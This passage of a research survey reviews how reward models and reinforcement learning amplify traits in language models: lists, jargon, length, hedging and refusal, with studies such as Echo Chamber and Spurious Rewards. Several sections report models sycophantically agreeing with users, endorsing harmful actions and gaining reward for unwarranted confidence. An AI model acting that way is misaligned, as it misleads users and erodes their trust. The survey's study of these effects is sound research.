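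Miscalibration also exceeded 50% for jargon, but this matters less for amplification. Reward models scored the jargon-heavy version higher in 47.5% of pairs, while humans preferred it in 20.9%. If a reward barely favours either version, training on it should add little jargon, but it also won't remove jargon the starting model already uses. Skew only roughly indicates the reward gap, because it measures how often one version scores higher, not by how much.

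The human votes are noisy too. Going by the agreement rates that Bharadwaj and colleagues report, all three judges agreed on only about 16% of the length pairs and 22% of the sycophancy pairs, excluding ties and three-way splits. Three judges picking between two responses at random would all agree 25% of the time. Disagreement among people therefore probably explains some of the miscalibration on those two features.

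### From training data to reward, and a repair

All four reward models learned from the same comparison dataset, Skywork. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one of the two answers contained a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. On the rewritten pairs, the five features correlated on average at −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models can magnify slight imbalances in their data, which would mean some exaggeration happens before reinforcement learning begins.

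The evidence for magnification is mixed. The figure for lists rose from 65.5% in the data to 89.5% in the audit, which looks like magnification, but people also chose lists far more often when the answers differed little in other ways. The figure for jargon fell from 54.4% to 47.5%. Planting list-heavy examples in preference data would test for magnification more directly.

The proposed fix adds new comparisons to the training data. The researchers took pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and kept the original winner. After further training on 500 to 1,000 such examples per feature, average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, while results on a general test of reward models barely changed. Miscalibration fell most for vagueness (22.8 points) and jargon (17.1 points). For length it fell by 3.4 points, well within the margin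 of error.

Miscalibration rose slightly, from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. In every new comparison, the feature appears only in the losing answer, so the reward model learns to penalise it even where people like it or don't mind it. The reward models already favoured sycophancy slightly less often than people did, and training on the new comparisons widened that difference.

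Developers' efforts to remove length bias can overshoot and leave reward models favouring short answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems, using a concise correct solution, a wrong solution of similar length, and a correct solution padded to nearly three times the length. A reward model that ignores length should prefer the correct solution to the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct one is padded. An older model often chose the padded correct solution over the wrong one, but did no better than chance when the two were of similar length. Several newer models, whose developers had selected training data to remove length bias, had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a short wrong solution above a long correct one.

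Whether a reward model favours long answers therefore depends on the model and probably on the task. A preference for length may explain the wordiness of one generation of assistants but not that of the next.

Fein and colleagues also tried a correction that needs no retraining. They averaged a reward model's internal activations over padded answers, subtracted the average over concise ones, and removed the resulting direction from the activations before calculating the score. This reduced the length bias without lowering accuracy on the concise solutions. Similar corrections worked for hedging and answer order, but did not work well for flattery, which seems to have no single direction that can be removed.

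### Agreement with the user

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) audited comparisons that raters had already made. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public data on helpfulness and used GPT-4 to record how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict the rater's choice from those differences. It was correct for 71.3% of pairs not used to fit it, about as accurate as a 52-billion-parameter preference model (another name for a reward model) trained on the same data.

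Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of which answer won, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also raised an answer's chances. No single feature shifted the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, but under the optimal-policy formula, even a preference that small can have a large effect. A 56 to 44 preference corresponds to a 0.24-point difference in reward. If flattery had that advantage and nothing else differed, its share of answers would rise from 10% to 27% at β = 5 and to 55% at β = 10.

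In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues tested whether the preference model used to train Claude 2 favoured agreement over truth. They collected 266 misconceptions and used the model to score three kinds of reply: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive endorsement of the mistake. The endorsement scored higher than the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored lower than the explained correction, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored higher 45% of the time.

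The 95% figure overstates the preference for flattery. People wrote the unexplained corrections, whereas each endorsement was the best of 4,096 attempts as ranked by a closely related preference model. The comparison with explained corrections is fairer, though the endorsements still benefited from that selection. Human judges also usually chose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They had no internet access, so on hard questions they may have picked the more convincing answer without knowing it was false. Shapira and colleagues found a positive reward gap on 30 to 40% of prompts, which also fits the conclusion that rewards favour agreement on a substantial minority of questions.

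Those judges were assessing someone else's mistake. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*), Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied advice about the user's own conduct. They first found that, on average, 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did.

- On 3,027 general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. The models' rate was 48% higher, apparently meaning percentage points.
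- On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The human rate was zero because the researchers had chosen posts that the community condemned.
- On 6,560 statements describing harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the action 47% of the time.

These rates count only replies that clearly took a side. On the general advice questions, a typical model did so in about 885 replies, well under a third of the total. When the models gave a verdict, they were much more likely than people to approve, but they often gave none.

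Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, people imagined being in a dispute where most observers had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either backed or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model set up either to back or to criticise them. Participants rated the agreeable replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and said they were about 13% more likely to return for similar advice. The agreeable replies also made them surer that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. The effect on their judgement was about the same whether they believed the reply came from a person or an AI.

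If developers train on users' ratings, this preference would give flattery a positive reward gap. The size of that gap is unknown, because each participant saw only one kind of reply, whereas reward models learn from choices between two. The experiments also included no neutral reply, so they show only a preference for approval over disapproval. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that flattery grows more when users judge their own conversations. The experiments don't settle this, because no outsiders rated the same replies.

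Replacing human raters with AI models doesn't remove the problem. Bharadwaj and colleagues used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges, and the models chose the more sycophantic version in about 75 to 85% of pairs, while people chose it in about 50%. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), Google's Gemma model compared answers using Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. The researchers fitted a reward model that gives each listed behaviour its own weight. Sycophancy received a positive weight, although the constitution explicitly discourages it. Because the weights are visible, developers can forbid positive ones for unwanted behaviour, which they can't do directly with an ordinary reward model.

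### Hedging, confidence and refusal

Reward models tend to penalise expressions of doubt. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports average scores of 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for statements with an expression of certainty and −1.86 for statements with an expression of doubt. Human raters also tended to reject hedged text, but they did not favour emphatic text. Training on these preferences should therefore make both kinds of expression rarer, especially expressions of doubt. Models trained with RLHF used more expressions of certainty than of doubt, while base models and models with only instruction tuning used more expressions of doubt.

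Penalising a hedge on a correct answer is reasonable, because a direct correct answer is more useful, so wrong answers are a better test of whether reward models favour unwarranted confidence. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before some answers and stated others without it. All five reward models tended to score a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. When the correct answer had the hedge, the models' accuracy in picking it fell by an average of 22.6%.

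Reward models also respond to stated confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), researchers attached different confidence scores to identical answers, and the reward models consistently favoured the higher score, whether raters had originally chosen or rejected the answer. A model can therefore earn more reward by claiming more confidence without becoming more accurate.

These results don't fit well with the complaint that reinforcement learning makes assistants hedge too much. Rewards like these should make hedging about facts less common, so an assistant that hedges more than its base model probably learned this from its SFT examples or from a reward that favours different traits.

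Some rewards do favour refusal, which is a different kind of caution. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti et al., 2025) examined an open reward model before and after training on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the dialogues for 19 features, and a regression estimated how many points each feature was worth. The reward for harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09 points, on a scale from about −8.5 to 6.2. The rewards for refusal and positive sentiment also rose, while the reward for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81.

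The same reward model was measured before and after, so the new data probably caused the change. But the regression gives refusal a single value across all requests, whether the model refuses to help with a crime or to explain how to stop a computer program. A positive value therefore doesn't show that the reward favours excessive caution. To test that, an auditor would need paired answers to harmless requests, one helpful and one a refusal.

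Revel and colleagues also found that the trained reward model disagreed with the human choice on 26% of pairs, which is close to the error rate of the much larger preference model in the sycophancy study. The raters may be partly responsible for this disagreement. On the pairs that the reward model got wrong both before and after training, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human choice only 34% of the time. Some of these human labels may be mistakes, or may reflect considerations that neither model captured.

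### A preference for familiar text

The features so far are specific habits. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose a more general one, typicality bias, meaning that raters prefer familiar text even when it is no better. They cite psychological research showing that people tend to like what they have met before and to trust what is easy to read. A base model assigns high probability to text resembling what it has often seen, so its probabilities can serve as a measure of familiarity. The proposed reward is

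reward = true quality + α × log(base model's probability of the answer),

where a positive α means that raters favour familiar text.

To estimate α, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate correctness and overall helpfulness separately. The more familiar answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating, and the estimate of α was 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B's base model and 0.65 using GLM 4.5's. Moving from one standard deviation below average familiarity to one above raised an answer's chance of being rated more helpful by 17 to 19 percentage points. But a familiar answer may also be clearer or better organised than an equally correct alternative, and α would include any reward for that.

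Putting this reward into the optimal-policy formula gives

optimal probability ∝ starting probability^(1 + αβ) × exp(β × true quality),

provided that training starts from the base model. Any positive α therefore causes sharpening, so typicality bias would give RLHF a reason to strengthen whatever the base model already favours, with no need for raters to like any particular habit.

*Verbalized Sampling* estimates α at 0.57 from the average log-probability per token, but that formula uses the total for the whole answer, so the estimate must be rescaled. For two answers of 200 tokens, the equivalent α is 0.57/200, or about 0.003. At β = 3 the power is then 1.01, which changes almost nothing. Without rescaling it would be 2.7, enough to turn a 2 to 1 lead into about 6.5 to 1. At β = 1,000, a common setting, the rescaled estimate gives a power of nearly 4. The bias could therefore cause severe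 sharpening of long answers, but only when β is large.

The method that gives the paper its name tries to recover lost variety by changing only the prompt. Instead of asking for a joke about coffee, the user asks for five jokes with their probabilities. The reasoning is that the most likely single joke is always the same, but the most likely set of five should contain several different ones. In creative writing, this produced 1.6 to 2.1 times the variety of an ordinary request, measured by how much the answers differed in meaning. In a test on Tülu 3 70B, the base model scored 22.5% for variety and the DPO version scored 5.3% with ordinary prompts. With the new prompt, the DPO version reached about 15%, or 66.8% of the base model's variety.

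Much of the benefit may come from asking for several answers at once. Human judges rated the variety of jokes at 1.83 out of 4 for single requests, 2.93 for a plain list and 3.01 for a list with probabilities. For poems, adding probabilities made a larger difference, with a rating of 2.39 against 2.07 for a plain list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for probabilities did about as well as asking for all the answers, or worse. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers to simple questions, the plain request covered 92.8% of the possible answers and the request with probabilities covered 87.2%.

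Either way, the trained model can still produce much of the variety that ordinary requests no longer bring out. This doesn't show that typicality bias caused the loss, because the prompt could work just as well if SFT or another part of training had caused it.

### When training departs from the incentive

An audit can show which traits a reward favours, but training may not strengthen those traits. Sharma and colleagues optimised against the same Claude 2 preference model in two ways. In one test of sycophancy, they gave a model a poem that the user had credited to the wrong poet and checked whether its analysis repeated the error. The error became less common when they used best-of-N selection on answers from a version of Claude 1.3 and raised N to 32, but more common during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2.

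The cause of the reversal is unclear because the two procedures used different starting models, and reinforcement learning also updated the model on many other prompts. Other kinds of sycophancy didn't all change in the same direction either. The model's feedback on arguments became more biased towards the user's opinion during reinforcement learning, while best-of-N selection made the model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer to a factual question.

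A reward can also undervalue honesty and still reduce flattery. The researchers made a second version of the preference model by adding a request for truthful answers to the start of each dialogue it scored. Best-of-N selection with the original model consistently gave more sycophantic answers than selection with this version, even on tests where the original reduced sycophancy. In another test, a model instructed to flatter generated 4,096 answers to each of the hardest misconceptions, and the original preference model picked a flattering one about 75% of the time. A judge that always preferred the truth would have done so only when no truthful answer was available, about 25% of the time.

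Claude 2 was already somewhat sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began. Sharma and colleagues infer that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed. They add that a reward that strongly discouraged sycophancy should have trained it out.

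## Experiments that control what a model knew before reinforcement learning

The developers of Llama and Qwen publish the weights of their base models but not the pretraining data, so when a style becomes more common during reinforcement learning, outsiders can't check how often it appeared in that data. Some researchers therefore pretrain small models on data they have chosen, then apply reinforcement learning and see which styles become more common.

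### Pretraining on known mixtures of styles

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 150 million or 1 billion parameters on mathematical text and up to three collections of solved problems, each in its own style. TinyGSM solutions are Python functions that all have the same name, OpenMathInstruct1 solutions put Python code between special tags, and OpenMathInstruct2 solutions are in ordinary prose. The researchers could therefore measure each style's share of a model's answers by searching for the function name or the tags.

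The models then went through PPO training on grade-school word problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, regardless of style. There was no SFT stage, so the styles came only from pretraining. With each mixture, one style came to dominate the outputs, usually within the first pass through the problems, and accuracy rose fastest during that shift.

Two runs with 150-million-parameter models show that it can be hard to predict which answer style reinforcement learning will amplify. The first model had seen TinyGSM once and OpenMathInstruct1 four times during pretraining. Before reinforcement learning, 62% of its answers were in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28% in the TinyGSM style. TinyGSM answers were more often correct, and after training the model used that style almost exclusively. The second model was pretrained on twice as much OpenMathInstruct1 data.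 Its starting shares were similar and its TinyGSM answers were also more accurate, but it settled on the OpenMathInstruct1 style and ended up less accurate than the first model.

In the first run, the style that earned more reward grew even though it started out rarer, which fits tilting, but the size of the change fits less well. The KL weight was 0.001, so by the optimal-policy formula wrong answers should almost disappear while correct ones keep their starting ratio. If, on a typical problem, OpenMathInstruct1 answers were right 10% of the time and TinyGSM answers 30%, correct answers in the two styles would make up 6.2% and 8.4% of the starting model's output, and TinyGSM's share at the optimum would be about 58%. Something in the training process must account for the rest of the takeover, perhaps the drift towards common correct answers that Sinha and colleagues describe, or the effect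 of using the same weights for every problem.

The second run looks more like sharpening, since the more common style won despite being less accurate. But sharpening alone can't explain why the two runs ended differently after starting with such similar shares. The extra data may have made OpenMathInstruct1 answers somewhat more accurate. If we treat each style's correct answers as a single answer in the drift equation, the style that produces more correct answers in total gets the stronger push. With OpenMathInstruct1 at 62% and TinyGSM at 28%, TinyGSM gets the stronger push only if it is more than 2.2 times as accurate. A modest improvement in OpenMathInstruct1's accuracy could therefore reverse the outcome, even if it remained less accurate than TinyGSM. Zhao and colleagues call the result a failure of reinforcement learning and don't settle its cause.

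### Model size, algorithm and KL penalty

During reinforcement learning, a 150-million-parameter model that Zhao and colleagues had pretrained on all three collections converged on TinyGSM's Python functions. A 1-billion-parameter model with the same pretraining data converged on prose. Prose was its rarest style at the start and less accurate than TinyGSM, so neither starting shares nor starting accuracies would have predicted this. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a larger model is better able to reach correct answers in prose. If so, the reward gap that decided the outcome may have developed during training, as the model improved faster in one style than another.

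Raising the weight of the KL penalty from 0.001 to 0.01 preserved some variety in the small model trained on all three collections. It still answered mostly in the TinyGSM style but kept giving some answers in prose, and its final accuracy was about the same. Removing the penalty gave results similar to those with a weight of 0.001.

GRPO also made the models converge on one style, though less steadily than PPO. In one run the model was moving towards prose, then switched to TinyGSM as its accuracy briefly collapsed. The higher KL weight didn't prevent convergence under GRPO, perhaps because the GRPO implementation applies the penalty in a different place.

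Expert iteration, a simpler method, caused much less convergence. The model writes 64 solutions to each problem, and the original base model then learns by SFT from the correct ones. Repeating this shifted the styles only slightly, but it also improved accuracy less. One model reached 60% accuracy with PPO but stayed below 45% after three rounds of expert iteration. Both methods favour correct answers regardless of style, so the choice of method affects how far a style grows even when the reward is the same.

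Reinforcement learning also amplified details that did not affect the reward. Zhao and colleagues pretrained a model only on TinyGSM, whose solutions repeat the question in a note inside the program. The model initially put either single or double quotation marks around this note. During reinforcement learning it settled on one kind, although the choice has no effect on what the program calculates. That kind may have tended to appear in correct solutions, or it may simply have been more common.

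### Matching the strategy to the problem

In *Select and Improve*, by contrast, the model kept more than one strategy. The researchers used SFT to teach "forward" and "backward" reasoning to a small Qwen model that had already had some post-training. The task was arithmetic with disguised numbers, so that the model couldn't rely on sums it already knew. Some problems gave a starting number and asked for the result of several operations, which suits forward reasoning, where the model works through the operations in order. Others gave the result and asked for the starting number, which suits backward reasoning, where the model undoes the operations from the end.

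The models first went through SFT on short problems, then GRPO on problems of six to nine steps. Their accuracy on new problems of six to nine steps changed as follows.

| Strategies in the SFT examples | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Backward only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
| Both | 47.0% | 95.7% |

The model that had learned both forward and backward reasoning at first chose between them more or less at random. Within about 40 steps of reinforcement learning, it had learned to use forward reasoning on one type of problem and backward reasoning on the other. Its accuracy then rose more slowly as it got better at carrying out each strategy. The model that had learned only backward reasoning improved from 38.9% to 96.0% accuracy on problems suited to that strategy, and did not improve on the others.

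*Select and Improve* treats amplification as a side effect of this routing, since each strategy's overall share depends on the mix of problems. The same may be true of habits such as backtracking, where a model notices a mistake and starts again. Backtracking often becomes more frequent during reinforcement learning, but a higher average could mean that the model backtracks more on every problem or only on those where it helps. Reporting the rate separately for each type of prompt would show which.

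It isn't clear why models matched their strategy to the type of problem in *Select and Improve* but converged on a single style in *Echo Chamber*. Each arithmetic strategy in *Select and Improve* worked far better on one type of problem, whereas a single style may have worked for nearly all the grade-school problems in *Echo Chamber*. *Select and Improve* also used a KL weight 50 times higher, which would have helped preserve both strategies.

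### Predicting the outcome from the base model

If reinforcement learning mainly builds on behaviors the starting model already has, sampling that model should give some warning of which behaviors could grow. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) tested this using two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, wrapping from nine to zero. Each test problem required a sequence of two to four operations, including both kinds.

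Qu gave small models different amounts of supervised training, then sampled 64 answers to each of 150 test problems before applying GRPO. The table shows the chance that a single answer was correct before and after GRPO. The results after GRPO are averages over three runs.

| Supervised practice | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Each operation separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% |
| The same, plus 100 combined examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% |
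| The same, plus 300 combined examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% |

Both models could perform each operation almost perfectly, but neither solved any test problems before seeing examples that combined the operations. Reinforcement learning achieved nothing for Qwen, as those failures would suggest, but Gemma improved. Qu checked the training problems and found that Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 at least once in 64 attempts. Those rare successes gave reinforcement learning something to strengthen. A trait that never appears in a test sample could grow in the same way if it occasionally appears on the training prompts.

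A nonzero starting rate can also be a poor predictor of the result of training. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared two checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B that each solved 3.5% of a set of synthetic arithmetic problems. After the same training with rewards for correct answers, the best run from one checkpoint reached 8.5% and the best from the other reached 55%. This agrees with the two *Echo Chamber* runs, which had similar starting shares but opposite outcomes.

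Qu also proposed measuring whether a model has the separate skills a task needs, but the experiments don't show that this improves on predictions made by sampling complete solutions. They also don't test the harder problem of predicting which of several successful styles will become dominant.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds or selects

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches models anything new, and much of the debate is about pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. According to Qu, Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained with reinforcement learning did better on a single attempt, but their base models often caught up when given many attempts. A solution that appears in 2% of answers has about a 99% chance of appearing at least once in 256 attempts. Raising its rate to 60% makes the model far more reliable but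 hardly changes pass@256. On this view, reinforcement learning mostly selects from what the base model can already do. *Echo Chamber* offers some support, since single-attempt accuracy rose while pass@64 fell slightly.

Other studies have found gains that selection doesn't easily explain. Qu reports that Yuan and colleagues taught models individual functions, then used reinforcement learning to teach combinations that the earlier training had left out. Bansal and colleagues found that reinforcement learning could raise pass@k even at high k when applied directly to pretraining checkpoints, whereas doing SFT first tended to narrow the output. In Qu's own experiments, the share of problems that Qwen3-1.7B with 100 combined examples solved in 64 attempts rose from 18% to 48%. But *Select and Improve* found no improvement on combined problems unless the SFT data already included some simple combinations.

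A user usually sees one answer, so if flattery rises from 2% to 60%, it makes little difference to them that the base model could already flatter. The dispute matters more for predicting which behaviours training could produce. Enough sampling from the starting model should reveal every habit that could grow if reinforcement learning only selects among existing behaviours, but if it can also combine existing skills in new ways, some of the resulting behaviour may not appear in any sample of practical size.

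### Rewards that carry no information

The experiments described so far rewarded correct answers, so any style that grew may have been linked to correctness. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) removed that link by assigning rewards at random. Outputs with a given trait then receive the same reward on average as outputs without it, so tilting can't explain any consistent growth in the trait.

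"Spurious Rewards" trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and gave each answer a 50% chance of earning a point, regardless of whether it was correct. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. Rewarding only correct answers raised it by 29.1 points. With random rewards, the share of answers containing Python code also rose, from 65% to 95.6%, although the model could not run the code and made up its output.

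The effect depended on the model. Before reinforcement learning, the models differed greatly in how often they wrote code and how much doing so helped.

| Model | Answers with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% |
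| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | – | 36.8% |

*Spurious Rewards* also gives 35% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy without code, but only 28% fits its overall accuracy of 49.4%.

Llama3.1-8B-Instruct wrote no code before training and didn't start during it. Its accuracy fell under random rewards, while OLMo2-7B's barely changed. Informative rewards shifted models toward whichever approach was more accurate, with or without code. In Qwen2.5-7B, whose answers were more accurate without code, rewarding correct answers made code less common. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found the same decline, and that random rewards did little to reduce code use in that model. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rewarding correct answers increased code use at first, then reduced it as the model improved at reasoning in words.

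Writing code seems to have caused some of the accuracy gain. When Shao and colleagues made Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin each answer with a sentence proposing to use Python, accuracy rose to 64.4% without any training. The same opening cut Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%. But code can't explain all the gains from uninformative rewards, because *Mirage or Method?* reports that a Llama model trained with such rewards improved on two kinds of logic task while writing almost no code.

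### The clipping explanation

GRPO subtracts the average reward of a group of answers from each answer's reward, so random rewards push an answer's probability up as often as down. Shao and colleagues trace the growth in code use to clipping, which limits how much one batch of answers can change the model. With a typical setting, clipping stops training from raising a rewarded token's probability once it reaches 1.2 times its value when the model wrote the answer. That limit is 6% for a token that started at 5%, but 108% for one that started at 90%, so the second token can never reach it. The researchers argue that over many random rewards this leaves a net push towards what the model already found likely, which amounts to a kind of sharpening.

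With clipping disabled, code use didn't show the same increase over 650 steps. But these runs varied widely, and some improved by chance. The first version of the paper didn't settle the exact mechanism, while the 2026 revision presents clipping as the explanation.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, trained the same model and got nearly the opposite result. Accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. Clipping affected no more than 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the rest of the update was at least 17 times as large as clipping's contribution. A small bias from clipping could still matter, because it would accumulate over many steps while random changes tend to cancel out. If the noise in each step were 17 times as large as the bias, and the steps were independent, the accumulated bias would match the accumulated noise after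 about 290 steps (17 squared). Shao and colleagues trained for 300 steps in their main experiments.

Chen and colleagues agree that clipping makes a model's output more concentrated. Under random rewards, the spread of probabilities over possible next tokens shrank with clipping and grew without it. Clipping, a safeguard in the training algorithm, can therefore make answers more alike even when no rater prefers any of them. This improves accuracy only if the answers that become more likely are correct.

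The paper attributes the accuracy gains to random rewards doing less harm to strong models when they reinforce wrong answers. A strong Llama model that had been trained on a reasoning model's outputs improved from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps of unclipped training before the run became unstable. But in the paper's mathematical model, random rewards give zero average push towards correct answers, however strong the language model is. The paper's explanation may therefore show why strong models are more stable, but not why they improve.

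### The contamination criticism

Some of the accuracy gain may have come from memory. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems, and Llama3.1-8B did so for 3.8%. Neither model could do this for any problem on a test published after the Qwen model. When Wu and colleagues trained and tested Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards produced steady gains but random rewards did not. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training with uninformative rewards switches the model from working problems out to retrieving stored answers.

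Wu and colleagues also found that the chat template lowered the base model's accuracy. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only restored the score the model could already reach without the template. This is the format problem described earlier, and it affects the accuracy figures more than the code-writing figures. A model that had memorised the test problems could still have become more inclined to write code.

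Contamination can't explain every gain, because Mao and colleagues found that OLMo 2 7B improved on synthetic problems. They compared a checkpoint from the end of general pretraining with one from early in mid-training, a later phase that uses more selective and task-focused data. In each comparison, both checkpoints learned from the same stored answers with the same random rewards, 16 times over. With answers written by the mid-training checkpoint, the pretraining checkpoint gained 2.9 percentage points on average and the mid-training checkpoint gained 13.7. With answers written by the pretraining checkpoint, the gains were 0.6 and 4.5 points, respectively.

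The best single run went from 13.5% to 80%, but choosing the best of 16 runs by score uses information about correctness that random rewards don't provide. The averages are a fairer measure, and they still show that identical training affected the two checkpoints differently. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced each question with random tokens. Some runs still improved greatly when the prompt kept its instruction to solve a maths problem, but none did without it. The instruction apparently brought out useful habits that random rewards could then strengthen.

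According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in RLVR rewards, the cause of these gains is unresolved because the experiments differ in their prompts, clipping and models. Code-writing still grew in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which shows that a habit can increase substantially during reinforcement learning even when the reward doesn't favour it.

### From reasoning styles to social traits

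These experiments measured reasoning styles, not flattery, caution or wordiness. Reasoning styles are convenient to study because a program can identify them and check whether the answers are correct. But they are more like stock phrases than general habits such as agreeing with the user, so sharpening may affect them more. A solution is also normally either a Python function or prose, so more of one style means less of the other. An answer can be long, flattering and cautious at once, so one of these traits can grow without displacing another.

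The rewards also differ. A correctness check favours a style only as far as it helps the model solve problems, and how much it helps can change as the model improves. A reward model may favour flattery throughout training, whether or not it helps the user. Drift and clipping could affect social traits too, but we can't predict from the near-total takeovers in *Echo Chamber* how far flattery would grow in a commercial assistant. The models in that paper were far smaller, went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, and trained on a single kind of problem.

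## Experiments that plant a bias or change the training method

Researchers can trace a bias from the raters to the finished assistant by planting one in the comparison data and measuring it at each later stage. Formatting suits this kind of experiment because they can add or remove lists and bold type without changing an answer's content.

### Planting a preference for lists

In *From Lists to Emojis* (2024), Zhang, Xiong and colleagues removed the formatted answers from a comparison dataset and trained a reward model on the rest. They tested it on 200 pairs of answers that differed only in whether they contained a list, and it scored the version with the list higher in 51% of them. They then added pairs that ranked an answer with a list above the same answer without one, and similar pairs for bold type.

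| Planted pairs as a share of the data | Preference for lists | Preference for bold type |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |
| 1.40% | 79.5% | – |

At 0.7%, the planted pairs numbered at most about 500. They probably had such a large effect because the reward model had no other evidence about lists. The experiment shows how few comparisons can create a preference. It doesn't confirm Bharadwaj and colleagues' suspicion that reward models magnify slight imbalances, because the planted pairs favoured lists 100% of the time and the reward model favoured them less often than that.

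Zhang and colleagues then planted both biases in one reward model, which preferred bold type in 83% of pairs and lists in 80%. Starting from a Llama 3 model that had been through only SFT, they used this reward model to train separate models with offline DPO, iterative DPO and PPO. Offline DPO used one large batch of the SFT model's answers. Iterative DPO split the same prompts into three rounds, and the latest model wrote the answers in each round.

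| Model | Answers with bold type | Answers with lists |
|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 0.4% | 27.0% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% |

Formatting grew most when the model kept training on its own newly generated answers. After one round on 20,000 prompts, iterative DPO had already produced about as much formatting as offline DPO did with 60,000. The KL penalty may explain part of the difference, because iterative DPO measured it from the latest model rather than the SFT model. If each round multiplies the odds that an answer contains a list by the same factor, three rounds multiply them by that factor cubed.

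Iterative DPO raised the odds of bold type about 100-fold and the odds of lists 3.4-fold, although the reward model favored bold type about as often as it favored lists. The reward gap may have been much larger for bold type than for lists.

The planted bias didn't cause all of this growth. Two models that other developers had trained from the same SFT model with ordinary reward models also formatted heavily. One used bold type in 41.5% of answers and lists in 48.7%, while the other used bold type in 7.9% and lists in 57.4%. In a separate experiment that started from Meta's finished Llama 3 assistant, offline DPO increased formatting even when the reward model had no planted bias. Planting extra examples of bold type increased its use further.

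Discarding every comparison that contained bold type or lists, in order to remove the bias, eliminated 57% of the pairs and made the reward model less accurate. A better method had the reward model produce separate scores for quality and formatting, and discouraged the quality score from varying with the formatting. This cut the preference for bold type from 89% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53%, with little or no loss of accuracy.

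### How much of RLHF's gain comes from length

Several early reward models strongly preferred longer answers. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of RLHF's apparent success came from that preference. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three datasets. WebGPT has questions with human comparisons, Stack has technical questions with answers ranked by upvotes, and RLCD has conversations with machine-made comparisons.

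To separate the effect of length from other improvements, they grouped answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each band. Rewards within the bands rise if training improves answers of a given length, but stay the same if training only makes answers longer, which moves them into higher-scoring bands.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens, before → after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
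| Share of reward gain within length bands | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over SFT: ordinary PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over SFT: PPO rewarding only length | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate over SFT: longest of eight SFT answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

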